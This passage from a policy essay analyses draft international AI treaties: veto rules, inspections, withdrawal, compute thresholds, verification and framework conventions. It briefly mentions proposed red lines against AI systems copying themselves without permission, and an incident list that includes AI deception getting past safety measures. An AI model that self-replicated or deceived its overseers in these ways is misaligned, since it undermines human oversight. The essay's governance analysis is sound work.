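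| Checks | Chip registers, inspectors in data centres, whistleblowers | Audits, reports from cloud providers, inspections | Lines must be verifiable, by no stated method |
| Countries outside | No AI chips, and possible attack if they train powerful AI | No provision, though trade benefits might attract them | No provision |
| Leaving | Twelve months' notice and the loss of large chip clusters | No provision | No provision |

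### Who can refuse a check

Under the Scher draft, each country would have 120 days to move its large chip clusters into declared facilities and would update its register of them every 90 days. For training runs between the two limits, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and approve the run in writing. Each country would have to admit surprise inspectors within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year.

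In the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, an Executive Council would approve surprise inspections by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Stockholm negotiators avoided this flaw in 1986 by letting an inspection go ahead even when the two governments involved disagreed about the reasons for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this treaty, similarly lets an inspection proceed unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

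The veto also affects disputes. A government accused of a breach must reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then find a violation, but again only by consensus, so it could never rule against Washington or Beijing. Compliance would therefore be closer to voluntary for the two largest countries, while small countries would be bound by the treaty.

The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem. They note that safety institutes may be able to do the most intrusive tests only on models from their own countries, so the institutes would need to accept one another's results. China had no official institute when they wrote, although five Chinese bodies shared the functions of one. If an American institute cleared an American model, Beijing would have little reason to believe the result. They suggest that an international institution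 handle inspections, which would reduce suspicion between states, but they do not suggest one for the decision to pause.

### Outsiders and leavers

Under the Scher draft, members could generally buy AI chips from one another, and non-members generally could not. If the United States and China both joined, this would end most American controls on chip sales to China. It would also give every other country a reason to join, as the trade rules did in the ozone agreement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, similarly proposes that access to global markets should depend on a country's domestic rules meeting global standards.

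The draft treaty has awkward terms for both powers. Selling chip-making equipment would need the Council's consensus, so the United States could keep blocking sales to China. The draft also bans research into better AI chips, which would leave China's chip industry stuck behind its competitors. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI. Each government would see its losses before signing, when it is much better to argue about them than twenty years later.

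A party could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", the same formula the United States used to leave the missile defence treaty in 2002. This trigger is perception-based, since the leaving state is the only judge of whether it has been met, and probably no large power would sign without it. Unusually, the leaving state would also have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during the twelve months' notice. It's hard to imagine the United States promising to do this, and slightly harder to imagine it dismantling its data centres because it had left a treaty.

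### Clauses that rest on perception

Article XII of the Scher draft is the most dangerous clause in the three proposals. It would let a state with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence, or imminently intends to, take "Protective Actions" ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The other parties would promise in advance not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

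Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one. Putting the threat in writing also let them attach conditions. The action must be proportionate and, outside emergencies, a last resort. The attacker must publicly state what would end it, and may not use it as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. These conditions are good, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have failed nearly all of them.

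But Russia in 2022 could quote only a politically binding rule, whereas a government that bombed a rival's laboratory under Article XII could quote a treaty and would be the only immediate judge of its own evidence. Negotiators could keep the conditions but drop the advance permission, leaving self-defence governed by the UN Charter. Or they could require an independent panel to confirm the evidence within, say, 72 hours. Scher and colleagues might reply that a project close to superintelligence would not leave that much time. If so, the permission is even riskier, because governments would be bombing one another on evidence nobody had time to check.

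Other proposals have smaller clauses of this kind. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) combines a precise cap on training with "a commitment to avoid an AI arms race". The cap needs no interpretation, but the commitment does, because each government could describe the other's next data centre as part of an arms race.

Red lines vary in how easily observers can tell whether they have been crossed. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists examples such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission, break into computers, or enable the development of weapons of mass destruction. Observers can see whether a system has copied itself, but the line on weapons is much harder to apply, since even a chemistry textbook helps a little with making them. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, points out that a model able to answer biology questions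 may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether novices get further with the model than without it. A red line with such a test would be close to a measurable trigger.

Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* lists mass surveillance among the bans that the petition's organisers have suggested. China and the United States could both readily sign such a ban, each reading it as aimed at the other's surveillance.

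### One sentence, two breaches

Suppose diplomats agree on this sentence: "States shall not develop AI in ways that undermine the security of others." It looks harmless, and every government could defend it at home.

A Chinese lawyer could argue that chip export controls are one of the "ways" in which the United States develops AI, since it does so partly by keeping the best chips from its competitors. The lawyer could add that, because China treats development as part of security, controls that hold back its development also undermine its security, and that the United States is in breach until it lifts them.

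An American lawyer could start from the Treasury secretary's warning about dangerous Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If China took the lead in such models, it could attack American networks faster than engineers could repair them. The lawyer could then argue that the sentence forbids a Chinese lead because it would undermine American security, and that Washington enforces the sentence through its chip controls. China could make the same argument against the existing American lead.

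Both readings are defensible because the sentence leaves so much undefined. "Develop" could mean training a model or the whole industrial policy behind it. The sentence also sets no threshold for "undermine," leaves open whether "security" includes trade, and gives no one the job of deciding. Adding "significantly" would only repeat the wording of Medvedev's 2009 draft, and adding "intentionally" would let any party excuse itself by denying intent.

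A better version has to drop the general idea and regulate one activity. The text is an illustration, not anyone's official proposal, and its figures are placeholders.

*Preamble:* Recognising that loss of human control over an advanced AI system could harm every State, including the State where it began,

1. Each Party shall prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from starting a large training run until 60 days after the Party has notified the Technical Secretariat.
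2. A large training run is one that uses more FLOP than the limit in Annex A, counted by the method in that Annex. The first limit is 10²⁶.
3. The Secretariat may check the count at any declared data centre. It shall inspect any other site within 48 hours of a Party's request, unless three-quarters of the Parties outside the dispute vote against it.
4. A Party that suspects a breach shall refer it to the Disputes Panel, which shall decide by majority within 30 days. No Party may treat another as in breach before the Panel decides.
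5. This Article does not restrict export controls, research, the capability of any model or any State's position in the AI market.
6. If this Article conflicts with a right of access to AI elsewhere in this agreement, this Article prevails.

The Panel would have five members. Each side would name one, and the other three would come from countries outside the dispute. If the two sides could not agree on those three within ten days, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration would choose them. Without a rule like that, a government can paralyse a panel by never appointing anyone. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear a case.

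The two lawyers now have much less room for rival readings. The Chinese complaint about chips fails under paragraph 5. The American complaint about a Chinese lead depends on whether a Chinese developer passed 10²⁶ FLOP and whether Beijing gave 60 days' notice.

Developers would still look for gaps. One could train a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stop, then continue with another 5 × 10²⁵. Each part is below the limit, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above it. Annex A therefore has to count all training of the same model as one run. Western governments accused Russia of similarly splitting its military exercises to stay below a limit.

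The new version also forbids far less than the old sentence seemed to. A government that gave notice could still train a very dangerous model. The 60 days would give others time to ask questions, and the Secretariat would learn how to do the counting that any stricter rule would require. Negotiators could add a separate article, with its own annex of tests, requiring models to be tested before release.

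### What each choice costs

The shared danger stays in the preamble, where it creates no duty that a government could stretch. Scher and colleagues do the same, copying the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose preamble begins with the devastation of nuclear war. But a strong preamble can keep out a government that would have accepted the duties. The Trump administration, for one, is unlikely to sign a sentence about the deaths of all people. It would have to believe much less to sign "could harm every State." Scher and colleagues similarly argue that governments might support a halt because of misuse or unemployment without worrying about runaway AI.

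Paragraph 6 ranks two clauses that will eventually conflict. Developing countries want access to AI, and some will see a training limit as a way to keep them behind. The OSCE governments left the clauses in paragraph 8 of their 1999 Charter unranked and are still arguing about them. The drawback of ranking is that countries that favour the lower-ranked clause will immediately ask for compensation. The ozone negotiators gave poorer countries extra time and later money. AI negotiators could offer subsidised computing power below the limit.

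For the same reason, paragraph 5 will be the hardest for China to accept. China would be giving up its best argument against chip controls and would want something in return. The Scher draft includes one possible concession, chip sales between members. A chip clause of that kind would be separate from the training clause, which could survive if the chip clause failed. Exemptions can also become loopholes. Under the Scher draft, the head of the technical body could allow training runs above the legal limit for activities such as medical technology, subject to an American or Chinese veto. A large enough medical model might also be good at many other tasks.

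Under paragraph 4, a panel makes the judgement instead of the party that feels wronged. Governments strongly dislike this, and the United States and China have both ignored international rulings that went against them. A panel can't force them to obey. It can only reject their claim that the text supports them, which nobody was able to do in the European dispute.

Definitions go into annexes so that technicians can change them without renegotiating the treaty. The alert channel between Washington and Beijing could use such an annex now to define an incident. GCSP's article lists incidents including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and the failure of safeguards against biological misuse. It also lists deception that gets past safety measures, but it would be much harder to agree on whether that had happened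 in a particular case. Weight theft and harmful cyberattacks would be enough to start with.

### A number that ages

The most serious technical objection to a fixed compute limit is that it constrains capability less and less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP will achieve in two years what takes 10²⁶ now, and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ will be enough after four years. The decline is also uneven. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

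Proposals for a threshold also call for revising it. Scholefield and colleagues review one plan in which governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year and another that proposes changes as often as every couple of months. GCSP's article recommends reviewing its threshold as algorithms improve. In the Scher draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either power could therefore let the limit become outdated by doing nothing.

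Annex A could reverse that default by lowering the limit by two-thirds every year unless the parties voted to keep it. A government that wanted a looser rule would then have to win a vote. The Montreal Protocol let its parties tighten their schedules by vote, but AI training, unlike chemicals, becomes more destructive every year. A falling limit would cover more developers each year, many of them building things that are routine by then. The parties could vote to stop the decline, using evidence from the Secretariat's tests.

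Scher and colleagues think that adjusting the threshold isn't enough and would also ban research into better training methods, which they call controversial and normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations, though a few people working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. The ban would also bring back the problem of interpretation that the threshold was meant to solve, since someone must decide whether a paper would "materially advance" superintelligence. A somewhat outdated threshold is acceptable in a notice rule but not in a treaty that promises to prevent superintelligence, which is why they need the ban.

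A numerical limit also has to be measurable in practice. Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps as "preempting disputes that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations of qualitative language", and cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That treaty is a mixed example because the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit while seismologists disagreed about how to convert a tremor into kilotons. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

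Compute is easier to measure than explosive yield, provided the parties agree on how to count it. Scholefield and colleagues report a disagreement over whether to include training after a model's main run, or even the compute the model uses to answer questions. Newer models gain a good deal from compute used to answer questions, but neither the Scher limits nor the redraft would count it.

### What inspectors would have to see

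Governments will worry that inspectors are spies, and some inspectors will be. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of nuclear, chemical and biological agreements, treats the trade-off between transparency and security as one of the main lessons for AI. *Treaty-Following AI* raises a related worry that monitoring how states use their AI agents would be an obstacle even among governments that signed in good faith.

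How much inspectors must see depends on what the clause forbids. For training runs between its two limits, the Scher draft would require developers to show the technical body all their training code and data. Inspectors could not take any of it away, but they could remember what they read. American companies would in effect reveal their most valuable secrets to a body that China helps run, and Chinese companies would have the same concern about the United States.

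Checking compliance with paragraph 3 of the redraft requires only a count. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so ten thousand would need about four months to reach 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre of that size from its power use and physical footprint. Inspectors could then estimate how much computing it does from its electricity use, heat and network traffic, without entering the rooms where the chips are. American inspectors did something similar under the INF Treaty when they stood outside a Soviet missile factory and weighed vehicles as they left.

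Such outside measurements may not distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), although in 2025 training needed much faster connections between chips. Chips that report on their own use would help, but Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take two to five years to develop. Military data centres are even harder to monitor. The Scher draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, which Scher and colleagues concede could look unfair.

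Experts disagree about whether limits on advanced AI can be verified. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from Oxford, warns that some of the problems with checking these limits may have no technical solution. The disagreement matters less for a count than for a judgement about what a model can do, because inspectors could confirm a figure of 10²⁶ within some margin, which the annex could state.

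### Fewer signatures

Precise commitments attract fewer signatures because governments can see what they are agreeing to. The Oxford paper makes the strongest form of this objection, finding no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, since both sides kept missiles on ships and aircraft. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute. The paper prefers an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but would require states to give up some sovereignty. Governments that refuse to report a training run seem unlikely to agree to hand over all their advanced AI development.

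The objection counts heavily against the Scher treaty, and Scher and colleagues say openly that the political will for it does not exist. It counts much less against notice, which restricts only secrecy. They also sketch a six-stage path to a safe superintelligence. In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of large training runs and exchange the locations of their data centres, which is about as much as the redraft would require.

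Narrow clauses can be easier to agree on. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, a law article, argues for targeted agreements on specific problems, such as autonomous weapons, because they leave countries less to bargain over. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly notes that governments dealt with nuclear weapons through a long series of treaties, beginning with a partial test ban in 1963, and never wrote one that covered everything.

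A precise text may also have to wait for a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become possible only after one. Frightened governments will sign whatever text is available. If that text is a promise not to undermine the security of others, lawyers will spend the following decades disputing what it means. Drafters who have already settled how to count a training run could offer governments a more precise text within a week of the crisis.

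### Vague texts that grow teeth

Some vague agreements have worked better than precise ones would have. The Helsinki Final Act is the best example, since dissidents and Western governments put its human-rights pledges to far more use than its Soviet signatories expected. A vague AI declaration that both Washington and Beijing accept could likewise achieve more than a precise one they refuse, which would have no effect.

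Vague texts sometimes gain real force, but their drafters can't control whom they are used against. The same series of documents that contained the human-rights pledges also gave Russia the no-expense rule. The pledges were more useful to citizens because an ordinary person could tell when a government had broken them. An ordinary person could also tell when a developer had broken the rule "Developers shall not punish employees who report safety concerns," but not "AI should be developed responsibly."

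A framework convention keeps some of the benefits of vagueness by letting governments agree on aims and institutions first and add detailed protocols later, as they did for climate change. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend a hybrid for AI, with a wide scope and specific obligations from the start wherever states already agree. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the hybrid would also list the future protocols, with dates for negotiating them. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, suggests a framework convention with later protocols for WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China has proposed.

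The hybrid seems the best answer to the objection, provided the broad part contains no duties. A convention could open with the shared danger, set up the Secretariat and the Panel, and include the training notice as its one firm obligation. Governments could then add protocols on testing or chips as they agreed on them. The risk is that they would sign the broad part and never negotiate the rest. They could borrow the rule from the pandemic talks that nobody signs until the annex is finished, apply it to Annex A, which is short, and leave the other protocols to their scheduled dates.
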